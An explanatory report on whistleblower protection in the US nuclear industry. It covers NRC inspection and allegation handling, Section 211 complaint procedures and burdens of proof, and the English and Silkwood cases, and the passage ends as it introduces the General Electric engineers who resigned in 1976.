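# Whistleblowers and employee protection in the nuclear industry

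## Why nuclear regulators depend on workers who report problems

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed and inspected civilian nuclear plants in the United States since 1975, when it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its inspectors see only a small part of the work at a plant. For the rest, the agency relies on the companies' own checks and on employees who speak up when those checks fail. Since 1978 a federal law, now Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, has forbidden nuclear employers to punish employees for speaking up.

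Some faults are nearly invisible to an outsider. After a welder joins two pipes, a technician should X-ray the joint and sign a record that it is sound. If the technician signs without taking the X-ray, the false record looks just like an honest one, and insulation or concrete may soon cover the weld. A shift crew can skip a monthly pump test and log a pass, and an inspector who reads the log a week later will not know. A plant may move hot used fuel into its storage pool sooner, or in larger amounts, than its licence allows, which was the issue at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in the 1990s. An inspector at the pool sees clear water, but the engineer who calculated the heat load knows that the cooling system may not cope.

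The NRC regularly handles cases of falsification. Wrongdoing, which includes falsified records and counterfeit parts, was the most common subject of the concerns it received in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Companies reported 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns themselves, often after an internal investigation, so the figure doesn't show how many of these cases began with an employee's tip.

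### Licensees, contractors and the licence

A licensee is the company or public body that holds the NRC licence, usually the plant's owner or operator. Licensees hire contractors for much of the design, welding, testing and maintenance, but they remain responsible for the contractors' work and treatment of staff. Under the NRC's 1996 policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns*, the agency may act against both the licensee and the contractor when a contractor punishes a worker for raising a concern.

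Federal rules also require quality assurance, a system of independent checks and records showing that nuclear work meets its specification. Quality assurance inspectors examine work done by others and refuse to sign if it falls short. They work for the licensee or a contractor, so a refusal can delay their own employer's work and cost it money. The checks do not always work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, monitored a selection of plants. Its report *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* counted more than 200 reported problems in one year and found that the plants' internal auditors had identified none of them.

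A licence requirement is anything a plant must do or stay within under its licence, its approved design or the NRC's rules. These requirements matter greatly because the NRC has no precise definition of safety. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* explained in 1997 that the NRC presumes a plant is safe if it runs within its approved design and the regulations. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, is Congress's audit agency.) A plant can therefore breach its licence for years with no visible harm, without anyone outside noticing that it can no longer be presumed safe. By the time of that review, the NRC had lost confidence that every plant still operated as designed and was asking all 110 plant licensees to certify that theirs did.

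### How much an inspector sees

GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) said it was "physically impossible" for NRC inspections to detect every hazard. The NRC inspects by sample. Its baseline programme, which applies to every plant, sets how many items to check in each area and estimates the hours needed. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) put the total for a two-reactor site at 2,018 hours a year, which is about what one full-time employee works and has to cover everything from fire doors to security. The staff proposed cutting the total by 38 percent, to 1,245 hours.

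The NRC's five commissioners approved the plan in March 2026, with changes. Engineering inspections, which look for design flaws hidden in safety systems, had taken an average of 280 hours a year, and the staff wanted to cut that to 175. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), which records the commissioners' decision, keeps the 175-hour inspection but requires it only every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year. The NRC (2026) announced that each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors, who work on site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, some other inspections will take place remotely where documents and staff interviews suffice. These remote inspections depend on honest documents and candid staff.

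The NRC staff had evidence to support the cut in inspections. Over 25 years, the annual number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that raise the risk of an accident) fell by about 60 percent. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years. These counts are good measures of visible failures but weaker evidence about hidden defects, because a false weld record appears in neither count until the weld fails or somebody reports it. The staff acknowledged that without large team inspections, the NRC might miss some latent problems.

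Many things besides inspection are also changing at the agency. In September 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, two senior Democrats on the appropriations committees, asked the NRC to account for an overhaul that covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They also asked whether it had weighed the combined effect on safety (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Fewer hours of inspection make workers' reports matter more, though nobody has yet measured by how much.

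### Which agency does what

If a contractor fires a pipefitter who has reported bad welds, different agencies deal with the welds and the firing.

If a pipefitter is fired after reporting problems with welds, the NRC can inspect the welds, order repairs and penalise the licensee. It can also investigate the firing and punish the company for it, because NRC rules prohibit retaliation (termed "discrimination" in NRC documents). It cannot reinstate the pipefitter or award lost pay, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* of March 2023.

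That power belongs to the Department of Labor, which does not decide whether the welds were safe. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates the worker's complaint and can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. Either side may then ask for a hearing before one of the department's administrative law judges, and may appeal the judge's decision to the department's Administrative Review Board.

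The two agencies signed an agreement in 1982 to share information. GAO found that, under their working arrangements, the NRC would not normally investigate a firing itself while Labor was looking into it, or after Labor had found no violation. Under the 1996 policy, the NRC may now investigate in parallel if the case seems important enough. A worker can thus win at one agency and lose at the other, or the NRC may fine the company while the worker's claim for lost pay is still waiting for a judge.

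The Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons sites and oversees their safety itself, while contractors run them. GAO (1981) found that the department's programme was not adequate to give employees safe working conditions, partly because of how it handled their complaints. In late 1997 the department began a trial of NRC-style regulation at six to ten sites, but it was unsure whether it wanted an outside regulator, according to GAO's *Department of Energy*. Section 211 covers some of these workers because it applies to certain department contractors and subcontractors, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Nuclear Industry Workers*.

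### Where a worker can take a concern

Workers take most concerns to a supervisor, and most go no further. The NRC wrote in 1996 that the industry raised and resolved hundreds of concerns a day. If the supervisor is the problem, the worker may be able to go elsewhere in the company, such as to a more senior manager with an open-door policy, the quality assurance group or an employee concerns program, which accepts safety concerns outside the chain of command. The NRC encourages such programs but does not require them.

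Workers can also report problems to the NRC by telephone, e-mail or letter, or by speaking to any of its staff. The agency prefers that they try their managers first, since the operator is best placed to fix the fault, but they may come to it "at any time" (NRC, 2017). The NRC calls such a report an allegation, meaning a claim of impropriety or inadequacy that has not yet been verified. A review board then decides whether to inspect or investigate, pass the matter to another agency, ask the licensee to look into it, or take no action. The company may therefore end up examining a complaint that a worker took to the NRC to bypass it. The NRC aims to finish simpler cases within six months. It shares the worker's name only with staff who need it, except in retaliation claims, because it cannot investigate a firing without naming the person fired.

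Workers can also report problems to Congress, and OSHA lists testimony before Congress among the acts the law protects. Going to the press is riskier because it is not on OSHA's list, and a worker who goes public may lose the confidentiality that the NRC otherwise offers.

### Chronology, 1974 to 2026

GAO is the source for most of the legal dates up to 1997.

- 1974: Congress passes the Energy Reorganization Act, which creates the NRC. Karen Silkwood, a plutonium worker who had raised safety complaints, dies in a car crash.
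- 1976: Three General Electric engineers resign and tell Congress that nuclear power is unsafe.
- 1978: Congress adds the employee protection provision now known as Section 211.
- 1982: The NRC issues its own rules against retaliation and signs its agreement with the Department of Labor.
- 1984: The owners of the nearly finished Zimmer reactor in Ohio give it up as a nuclear plant after disputes over the quality of its construction.
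- 1992: Congress gives workers longer to file, changes the burden of proof and expressly protects reports made to an employer.
- 1994: An NRC review team concludes that the existing system does not protect workers enough.
- 1996: The NRC publishes its policy on raising concerns without fear, while all three Millstone reactors stand idle.
- 1997: OSHA takes over the first investigation of workers' complaints.
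- 2000: The NRC starts its present system of reactor oversight.
- 2002: Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) admits to false inspection records, two years after a contractor's former inspector wrote to the Japanese government.
- 2005: Congress extends Section 211 to the staff of the NRC and the Department of Energy. The NRC issues guidance on workplace climate that requires no specific action.
- 2024 and 2025: Congress, in the ADVANCE Act, and President Trump, in Executive Order 14300, direct the NRC to streamline its oversight.
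- March 2026: The NRC adopts the 38 percent cut in baseline inspection hours.
- October 2026: The NRC tells the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan that workers in two departments are hesitant to raise safety concerns.

### Four questions and a missing comparison

Whether the law did any good depends on whether workers knew of a problem, whether they reported it, whether anyone fixed it, and what happened to the workers afterwards. Case files can often show all of this for one person at one plant, but they cannot show what the law contributed, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

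Measuring how much workers see that inspectors miss would require a full list of a plant's defects, including those nobody ever found. After a scandal, it is usually easy to find employees who knew about the problem, but nobody looks for such employees at plants where no scandal broke. The 1978 law's effect on reporting is also hard to measure. Silkwood and the General Electric engineers spoke out before the law existed, so some of the workers who came forward later would presumably have done so without it. Only the other workers' reports can be attributed to the law, and those workers are hard to identify, even by asking them.

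When a report leads to a repair, its value depends on how much later an inspector or a failed pump would have exposed the same fault, which might be a month or ten years. Comparing workers who reported problems with similar colleagues who kept quiet would show how much reporting harmed them. Comparing them with people who reported without legal protection would show how much of that harm the law prevented. Complaints at the Department of Labor can't be used for either comparison, because people file them when they believe their employer has punished them, and a worker whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem has no reason to file.

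A regulator cannot tell from the number of reports alone how many problems a plant has, because unreported problems leave no record. The number of reports is roughly the number of problems, times the share that workers notice, times the share of noticed problems that they report. In a hypothetical example, ten reports could come from a plant with 100 problems where workers notice half and report a fifth of those, or from a plant with 20 problems where workers notice half and report all of those. The regulator would see ten reports in either case, even though workers at the first plant know of 40 more problems.

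The NRC received one allegation about the Palisades plant in 2022, one in 2023, three in 2024, eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to its *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The rise could reflect more faults, more trust in the NRC or less trust in the plant's managers, and work to restart the closed plant may also have contributed. NRC inspectors who spent part of summer 2026 at the site reported no violations and found most staff willing to speak up. But the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) concluded that supply chain and quality assurance, the departments that buy the parts and check the work, had a chilled work environment, meaning that a group of employees holds back from reporting problems. The NRC judged that other safeguards, such as independent verification, kept the plant safe. That may well be right, but the absence of violations is weak evidence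 for it when some of the people best placed to notice a violation are reluctant to report it.

A survey of workers would help because it can reach people who never reported anything. GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* urged the NRC to use a survey or another systematic method to learn whether employees felt free to report hazards. GAO later recorded that the NRC had acted on two parts of its advice. The NRC began tracking settlements, and in 1999 it decided to enclose feedback forms with the letters that close allegation cases, though these forms go only to people who have already reported a concern.

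## What Section 211 protects and how a complaint proceeds

Congress passed the employee protection provision in November 1978 mainly to protect workers who talked to the government. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-08* (1984) attributed the law to a strong feeling in Congress that nuclear employees should not be fired for contacting the agency. Congress modelled the provision on a similar one for miners, according to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, a collection of case summaries.

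The original text protected workers who started, testified in, or assisted in a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, or who assisted in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. A worker had 30 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. Over the next 14 years, court rulings and slow cases exposed gaps in several of these clauses. Congress rewrote much of the provision in 1992 and added to it in 2005.

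### Who counts as an employer

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, covers companies that hold or have applied for a licence, along with their contractors and subcontractors. The licence can come from the NRC or from a state that regulates certain radioactive materials by agreement with the NRC. The law reaches well beyond power plants. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, last revised in December 2021, gives as examples a security firm that guards a plant, a pharmacy that makes radioactive medicines and a cancer research centre. Former employees and job applicants can also complain.

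Workers at the nuclear weapons sites had weaker protection before 1992. In 1991 a federal judge dismissed a case brought by a former contractor employee who had reported safety violations at Hanford, a Department of Energy site in Washington State. The judge reasoned that Congress had chosen not to protect employees of the department's private contractors. The 1992 amendments overrode that ruling by including most of those contractors in the law's definition of employers, according to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act* (1992), a copy of the statute marked up by staff of that department's judges. The law still does not cover contractors in the naval reactor programme.

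In 2005 Congress extended Section 211 to the NRC, its contractors and the Department of Energy. The change has had little practical effect on the two agencies. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress waives that immunity, and a federal appeals court held in 2021 that the 2005 wording did not waive it. OSHA therefore tells its investigators to dismiss complaints against either agency. They can still investigate the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that runs nuclear plants, because the law that created it allows people to sue it.

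### What counts as protected activity

Section 211 now forbids an employer to punish an employee who has:

- told the employer about an alleged violation of the nuclear safety laws;
- refused to take part in an unlawful practice, after pointing out the illegality to the employer;
- testified before Congress, or in a federal or state proceeding, about those laws;
- started a proceeding to enforce them, or been about to;
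- testified in such a proceeding, or been about to; or
- helped with such a proceeding, or with any other action that serves the aims of those laws.

Congress added the first three items in 1992. The first item settled a dispute among the federal appeals courts, each of which sets the law for a group of states. The 1978 text did not mention reports to an employer, so courts had to decide whether such a report counted as assisting in a proceeding or as an "action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear laws.

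In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc.* (1984), the Ninth Circuit treated internal complaints as protected, stressing the law's broad purpose of protecting workers who raise concerns about safety and quality. Mackowiak, a quality control inspector, had lost his job in a staff reduction in January 1982. He argued that the real reasons were his zeal as an inspector and his reports to the NRC.

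Six months later, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Charles Atchison was a quality control inspector for Brown & Root, the main contractor building the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. His job included writing nonconformance reports, the internal forms that record work failing to meet its specification. The Secretary of Labor found that the company had dismissed Atchison for protected conduct. The court overturned that finding because it concluded that the law did not protect filing such a report.

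The Tenth Circuit later followed *Mackowiak* in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985), which concerned James Wells, a quality assurance inspector at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. Inspectors doing much the same work thus had different rights depending on where they worked. The Fifth Circuit's reading gave workers a reason to bypass their employer, because it protected a call to the NRC but not a report to a supervisor. Earlier in 1984, however, the NRC had urged companies to build internal channels so that fewer concerns would reach the agency.

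The 1992 amendment rejected the Fifth Circuit's position, but only for new claims. Macktal, a worker who had filed a complaint against Brown & Root in the 1980s, did not get a hearing until February 1996. The judge then refused to consider his internal complaints, and the Administrative Review Board dismissed the case in 1998 (Fifth Circuit, 1999).

Workers must honestly believe that there is a violation or danger, and a reasonable person with the same training and experience must be able to share that belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. An experienced safety engineer may therefore have to meet a higher standard than a junior technician. OSHA gives the example of a worker who refuses to continue a job without a dust mask because the air may be contaminated. The law protects the refusal at first, but if the foreman then tests the air, finds no detectable contamination and explains the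 result, the worker needs reasonable grounds to keep refusing.

The report must also be specific enough for the employer to investigate. In another of OSHA's examples, a janitor who refuses to enter parts of a plant and will say only that it "just isn't safe" is probably being too vague. The subject matters too, because a different law covers ordinary workplace hazards, such as electrical cords that people might trip over at an NRC-licensed research centre.

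The statute does not mention journalists, but according to OSHA's guide, telling the news media about a nuclear hazard is protected if it could lead to a federal investigation. The guide cites a 2002 decision by the Administrative Review Board. It says warnings to co-workers can also be protected, citing a 1997 Eleventh Circuit decision about fire hazards around a reactor.

### Punishment, deliberate violations and remedies

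The law covers dismissal and any other discrimination over pay or working conditions. OSHA calls such treatment an adverse action and asks whether it might discourage a reasonable employee from reporting. A demotion, a disciplinary notice or a denial of overtime can qualify. The Department of Labor's rules also forbid threats and blacklisting.

Employees lose protection if they deliberately cause a violation without direction from the employer. The employer has to raise this defence and show that the employee knew the conduct was illegal or recklessly ignored the possibility. A technician who fakes an X-ray record on a supervisor's orders and later reports it therefore keeps the law's protection, but one who fakes it on their own initiative to save time does not.

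If the worker wins, the department must order the employer to end the violation and reinstate the worker with back pay. It may add compensatory damages, such as for distress. The employer must also pay the worker's reasonable legal costs if the worker requests it. The department cannot award punitive damages, which can far exceed the worker's loss. A federal court may award them, but only when the Secretary of Labor sues an employer that has disobeyed an order.

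### Vera English and the 30-day deadline

The Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990) arose from a case in which a judge had agreed with the worker, but she received no remedy. Vera English was a laboratory technician at a General Electric fuel plant in North Carolina. In February 1984 she complained to managers and the NRC that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she left a contaminated table uncleaned, marked the spots with red tape and showed them to her supervisor several days later. The company charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination and moved her to other work. It confirmed the discipline on 15 May, and her employment ended on 30 July.

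English complained to the Department of Labor in August. An administrative law judge found that the company had retaliated and that she had not deliberately caused a violation. But the Secretary of Labor dismissed the complaint as late because the 30-day filing limit ran from the notice of 15 May and expired while English was still employed. Under the 180-day limit that Congress adopted in 1992, the August complaint would have been on time.

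English then sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that General Electric had removed her from the laboratory under guard, called her paranoid and kept her apart from colleagues, even at lunch. Two lower courts dismissed the claim. They believed Congress had meant Section 210, as Section 211 was then numbered, to be the only remedy, partly because it had short deadlines and generally allowed no punitive damages.

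The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, but it regarded protecting employees as the "paramount" purpose of this provision. General Electric argued that workers with a state remedy might skip the federal one and leave regulators unaware of hazards. The justices found some merit in this but answered that many workers who suffer retaliation have already told a federal agency about the hazard. Congress wrote the same principle into the statute in 1992, so a worker today can pursue state claims as well. The usefulness of those claims depends on the state. The trial court had also ruled that English had no valid wrongful discharge claim under North Carolina law.

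### From complaint to final decision

Suppose an inspector working for a plant contractor reports a bad weld to a supervisor on 1 March. On 5 April, the contractor tells the inspector that it is ending the job as part of a layoff. The inspector has until 2 October to complain to OSHA, by telephone if necessary and in any language. If the employer never put up the required notice of workers' rights, the deadline generally does not apply until the inspector learns of those rights. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the main steps in *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions* (2011), as amended.

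| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to OSHA | Worker | 180 days after the employer communicates its decision |
| Written reply | Employer | 20 days after notice of the complaint |
| Findings | OSHA | 30 days after the complaint |
| Objection and request for a hearing | Either side | 30 days after receiving the findings |
| Petition to the Administrative Review Board | Either side | 10 business days after the judge's decision |
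| Decision whether to take the case | Board | 30 days after the petition |
| Final decision | Board | 90 days after the original complaint |
| Petition to a federal court of appeals | Either side | 60 days after the final order |

The 90-day limit is unrealistic for a case that goes through every step, and actual cases often take years. If OSHA and the parties use all the time the rules give them, and the Board takes its full 30 days to accept the case, the process takes more than 100 days, not counting the hearing.

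An administrative law judge hears the case afresh, so a worker who lost at OSHA can still win. OSHA usually takes no part, and its file does not automatically become evidence, so each side must present its own documents and witnesses. The Board then reviews the judge's legal conclusions, but it accepts the findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The Secretary of Labor may choose to review the Board's decision before the case goes to a court of appeals.

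The stage of the case also determines whether a successful worker can go back to work. If OSHA orders reinstatement, the employer can suspend the order by objecting. An administrative law judge's order takes effect at once, except for compensatory damages, and an appeal does not suspend it unless the Board finds exceptional circumstances.

Congress created this rule in 1992 because of cases like that of Carolyn Larry, an employee of the power company Detroit Edison. A judge ruled in her favour in October 1986, but the ruling was only a recommendation, and the Secretary of Labor did not order relief until June 1991.

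The 2005 amendments gave workers a way around such delays. If a year passes without a final decision, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can give 15 days' notice and take the case to a federal district court. That court also hears the case from the beginning, so a worker who is close to a decision at the department may have little to gain by moving it.

The worker and employer can settle at any stage, but the Department of Labor must approve the terms, and NRC rules forbid any term that would stop the worker from reporting safety problems.

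### What each side must prove

Before 1992 the department took its test from a Supreme Court case about a teacher who had lost a job after criticising a school policy. The worker had to show that protected activity was a motivating factor in the employer's decision, but the employer could still win by showing that it would more likely than not have done the same thing anyway. Congress then eased the worker's burden of proof and raised the employer's, but it also required a prima facie showing before any investigation, to weed out frivolous complaints.

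For that showing, the inspector must point to facts suggesting that:

1. the inspector reported the weld;
2. the contractor knew or suspected this;
3. the contractor then took an adverse action; and
4. the report contributed to that action.

Timing alone can establish the last point if the layoff came "shortly after" the report. The rules set no number of days, but five weeks would probably be soon enough. The contractor can still prevent an investigation if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have laid off the inspector anyway.

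Suppose the case reaches a judge. The contractor had to cut its 20 inspectors to 14, so it scored each one out of 100 and laid off the six with the lowest scores. The inspector scored 61, and the lowest-scoring colleague who stayed had 64. The supervisor had given the inspector nine points out of ten for teamwork a year earlier, but gave only four after the weld report. With the earlier mark, the inspector would have scored 66 and kept the job.

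The inspector must prove that the weld report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor. OSHA defines this as anything that, alone or with other factors, "in any way affects the outcome of a decision". The report need not be the main reason, and the inspector need not show that the layoff itself was a sham. The lower mark and the timing might persuade the judge, especially alongside an e-mail complaining that the report had delayed the job.

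The burden then shifts to the contractor, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have laid off the inspector even without the weld report. Colleagues' complaints from January and February about the inspector's teamwork would help, as would a draft layoff list from February that included the inspector. The supervisor's testimony a year later that the inspector was difficult would be much weaker evidence.

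"Clear and convincing" has no official percentage, but it means something like highly probable. Suppose the judge finds that the report contributed to the layoff, but sees a 60 percent chance that the contractor would have laid off the inspector anyway. The contractor would win under the old test because 60 percent is more likely than not, but the inspector should win under the present test because 60 percent leaves too much doubt. If the contractor meets the higher standard, the inspector gets nothing, even though the report contributed to the layoff.

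The inspector does not have to prove that the supervisor was angry or wanted revenge. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court settled this point under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud. UBS, a securities firm, had dismissed research analyst Trevor Murray soon after he told a supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove retaliatory intent.

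The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that an employer discriminates when it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even if it feels no hostility. The case did not involve nuclear workers, but the reasoning should apply to them because Section 211 uses very similar language and the same two burdens. The inspector could then win even if the supervisor bore no grudge and lowered the mark only because weld reports slow down the work.

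In a 1995 case involving Florida Power, the Secretary of Labor explained that the law does not protect workers from unreasonable or arbitrary decisions that have nothing to do with protected activity. For example, if the supervisor lowered the mark because of a quarrel about parking, the inspector would lose.

### The NRC's parallel rule

The inspector can also report the layoff to the NRC. The NRC's rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.7, dates from 1982 and forbids the same kinds of retaliation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011), the agency may fine the licensee or the contractor, or suspend or revoke a licence. It may also act against the manager responsible, according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*. The rule refers workers seeking reinstatement or lost pay to the Department of Labor.

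The NRC can act without waiting for the Department of Labor to find retaliation. It took that position in 1986 when it penalized Duke Power over the treatment of quality assurance staff at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. A federal appeals court later explained that the department decides one worker's claim, while the NRC considers whether the employer's conduct is discouraging other workers from speaking up.

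The 1992 amendments also bar the NRC from delaying action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Department of Labor decides that there was no retaliation, the NRC may not treat that decision as evidence that there is no hazard.

A report to the NRC does not count as a complaint to the Department of Labor, so the inspector must still file one within 180 days. The NRC's rules are not a reliable guide to where to file it. The matching rule for companies that handle plutonium or enriched uranium, also titled *Employee protection* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still directed workers to the department's Wage and Hour Division in July 2026. OSHA took over these investigations in 1997.

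## Before the law: Karen Silkwood and the General Electric engineers

Nuclear workers had a little protection before 1978. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, barred licensees from punishing workers who complained about radiation safety in their workplace, but the rule gave workers no way to win back a job. The *Brief of William Smart in Support of Exception to Initial Decision*, which lawyers filed in 1978 for a fired construction worker, includes the rule's text. Some workers could also turn to a union contract or the National Labor Relations Board, which protects union activity. Karen Silkwood, three General Electric engineers and an NRC engineer spoke out under these arrangements, and their cases show how concerns surfaced before Congress acted.

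### The Kerr-McGee plant

Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at Kerr-McGee's Cimarron plant near Crescent, Oklahoma. The plant made uranium pellets for commercial reactors. It also made plutonium fuel rods for the Fast Flux Test Facility, a government test reactor then under construction at Hanford.

Silkwood belonged to the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union, whose local branch struck for better pay, training and safety programmes a few months after she joined the company in 1972. The strike failed after ten weeks, when the company told workers to sign a contract or be fired, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. In spring 1974 the plant fell behind on production and moved to twelve-hour shifts and seven-day weeks, and spills became more common. Time's *The Silkwood Mystery* reported that by the end of that year the Commission had records of 17 safety lapses since 1970, which had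 contaminated 73 employees.

On 27 September 1974, Silkwood and other union representatives took a series of complaints about working conditions to the Atomic Energy Commission. Its officials had already heard about problems at the plant in December 1973, when Tom Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, telephoned about a letter describing them, according to the Commission's *December 3 & 5 Telephone Conversation with Cochran and Tamplin* (1974).

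The Commission investigated 39 allegations about working conditions and found at least some substance in 20. Only three of those 20 involved violations, according to GAO (1975), which reviewed the investigations for a Senate subcommittee:

- The plant had used plutonium metal, which its licence did not allow.
- On two occasions a laboratory glovebox (a sealed box that workers reach into through fixed gloves) had held more plutonium than its safety limit.
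- The company had not reported a spill within 24 hours, although the clean-up took 40 hours.

Twenty complaints were true in whole or part, but only three described violations of specific safety requirements. Both Kerr-McGee's defenders and the union could therefore cite these figures in their favor.

The union also had its own reasons to complain. Some employees had petitioned in early September to leave it, and contract talks were due in November. An internal NRC document noted this timing and added that the union had raised none of the complaints at its monthly safety meetings with the company. The timing may explain why the union went to the government when it did, but it doesn't make the 20 complaints less accurate.

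A separate charge concerned the quality records for the plutonium fuel rods. After Silkwood's death, the union gave the Commission taped interviews with confidential informants. One quality control analyst then admitted touching up photographic negatives of weld samples with a felt-tip pen. The analyst said the pen covered darkroom marks, not weld flaws, and that a rejected photograph would have meant redoing the whole sample. Three analysts also believed a colleague knew the acceptable range before testing fuel pellets. That colleague, who did most of the tests and earned far more overtime than the others, denied it but admitted a supervisor had once supplied an answer.

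Commission inspectors found some support for both charges. A government task force later concluded that the rods met their specification and that the union's quality charges were unsubstantiated. GAO asked how independent the task force was. One member came from the Hanford laboratory that would run the reactor, and another worked for Westinghouse, which was heavily involved in the project. The government also had only two suppliers of this fuel, and Kerr-McGee had said it would take no further contracts unless the investigators charged or cleared the company. The task force's members said none of this had influenced them. The negatives had been retouched, however, and this came to light through workers who trusted the union with their names.

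### The contamination and the crash

On 5 November 1974, Silkwood found plutonium on her hands after working at a glovebox. Staff washed it off and tested the gloves, but found no leaks. The next day she did only paperwork, yet a monitor again detected contamination. On 7 November she already had high levels when she arrived at work. A company team then found plutonium in several rooms of the apartment she shared with another Kerr-McGee analyst, who was also contaminated.

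The plutonium came from the plant, as Kerr-McGee later accepted in court. No more than 0.0003 grams was found on the two women and in the apartment, and Silkwood's body contained less than half the permitted maximum. Urine samples she had provided contained a form of plutonium that the body cannot excrete, so somebody must have added it afterwards. The Commission concluded that her contamination probably did not result from an accident in the plant.

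Nobody has established who was responsible for contaminating Silkwood. Kerr-McGee alleged that she had taken the plutonium herself to embarrass the company, but a jury rejected this. Others suspected that someone else had contaminated her to frighten or discredit her, but no investigator found evidence identifying a culprit. The Commission's finding about the plant is consistent with either account.

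Silkwood died on the evening of 13 November, when her car left the road on the way to a meeting with a union official and a *New York Times* reporter. The union said she was bringing evidence of safety hazards and falsified quality records. The state highway patrol reported the crash as an accident, but the union alleged that another vehicle had struck her car and pushed it off the road. An investigator hired by the union pointed to a dent in the rear bumper. The post-mortem found a sedative in her blood, which would fit a driver falling asleep, but neither finding is conclusive.

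The fate of her documents is also uncertain. A government inspector who checked the impounded car for radiation saw papers in it but later could not describe them. With her parents' permission, officials released the car's contents, including some papers on health and safety at the plant, to her boyfriend. The union maintained that other papers were missing. GAO did not pursue the point because the FBI might investigate it.

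Silkwood's colleagues made the clearest complaint of retaliation. In January 1975 the union alleged to the NRC that Kerr-McGee had asked employees to take lie-detector tests to find out who was talking to the union and the government. It also alleged that the company had moved several of them to an isolated warehouse, then dismissed a former union committeeman and given the branch chairman the dirtiest job in the plant. The government was slow to investigate. The NRC referred the matter to the FBI, and the National Labor Relations Board stopped its own inquiry to avoid interfering with the FBI. By May the Justice Department was still considering whether to investigate. The 1973 rule covered this kind of complaint, but no agency had a deadline for deciding it or a clear duty to reinstate a worker.

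### *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*

Silkwood's father, Bill, sued Kerr-McGee on behalf of her estate, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court a decade after her death. He sought compensation under Oklahoma law for the harm that escaped plutonium had done to her body and belongings. He did not ask the jury to decide whether the company had punished her for complaining, and his claim would have been much the same if she had never complained. Her death was not part of the claim either, and *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984) describes the crash as "unrelated".

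At the trial, a Kerr-McGee witness conceded that the amount of plutonium missing from the company's accounts had exceeded the permitted limit. The shortfall for 1972 to 1976 was 4.4 kilograms, or 0.522 percent of the plutonium received, against a limit of 0.5 percent. An NRC official testified that the company had not kept radiation exposures as low as reasonably achievable, but that no staff had been seriously exposed. In 1979 the jury found that the company had negligently let plutonium escape. It awarded $500,000 for personal injury, $5,000 for property and $10 million in punitive damages.

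A divided appeals court upheld only the $5,000. It ruled that Oklahoma's workers' compensation scheme was the only remedy for the injury. It also struck down the punitive damages, reasoning that a large award meant to deter unsafe conduct intrudes on federal safety regulation as much as a state law would.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on punitive damages by five votes to four. The majority found nothing to show that Congress meant to rule out such damages. In the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a compensation scheme for nuclear accidents, Congress had assumed that injured people could sue under state law, even though it knew that safety regulation was a federal matter. The lower court's reasoning still had some force, because the Supreme Court had confirmed in 1983 that states may not regulate nuclear safety, and a $10 million punishment would plainly influence how a company ran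 its plant.

Federal law would therefore bar a state award only if the award made compliance with federal law impossible or frustrated a federal aim. The majority found no such conflict, since a company can pay both an NRC fine and punitive damages for the same incident. Congress wanted to encourage nuclear power, but not by leaving injured people without an adequate remedy.

The ruling returned the case to the lower courts and did not by itself restore the $10 million. In 1986 Kerr-McGee settled with the estate for $1.38 million and admitted no liability.

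In 1990, the Supreme Court relied on *Silkwood* when it considered Vera English's suit against General Electric. The justices thought it would be odd if Congress had allowed state suits over radiation injuries but barred those over retaliation against people who report hazards.

### The engineers who resigned

Silkwood's complaints concerned one plant, but in early 1976 four engineers gave up their jobs to question the design and licensing of whole groups of reactors.

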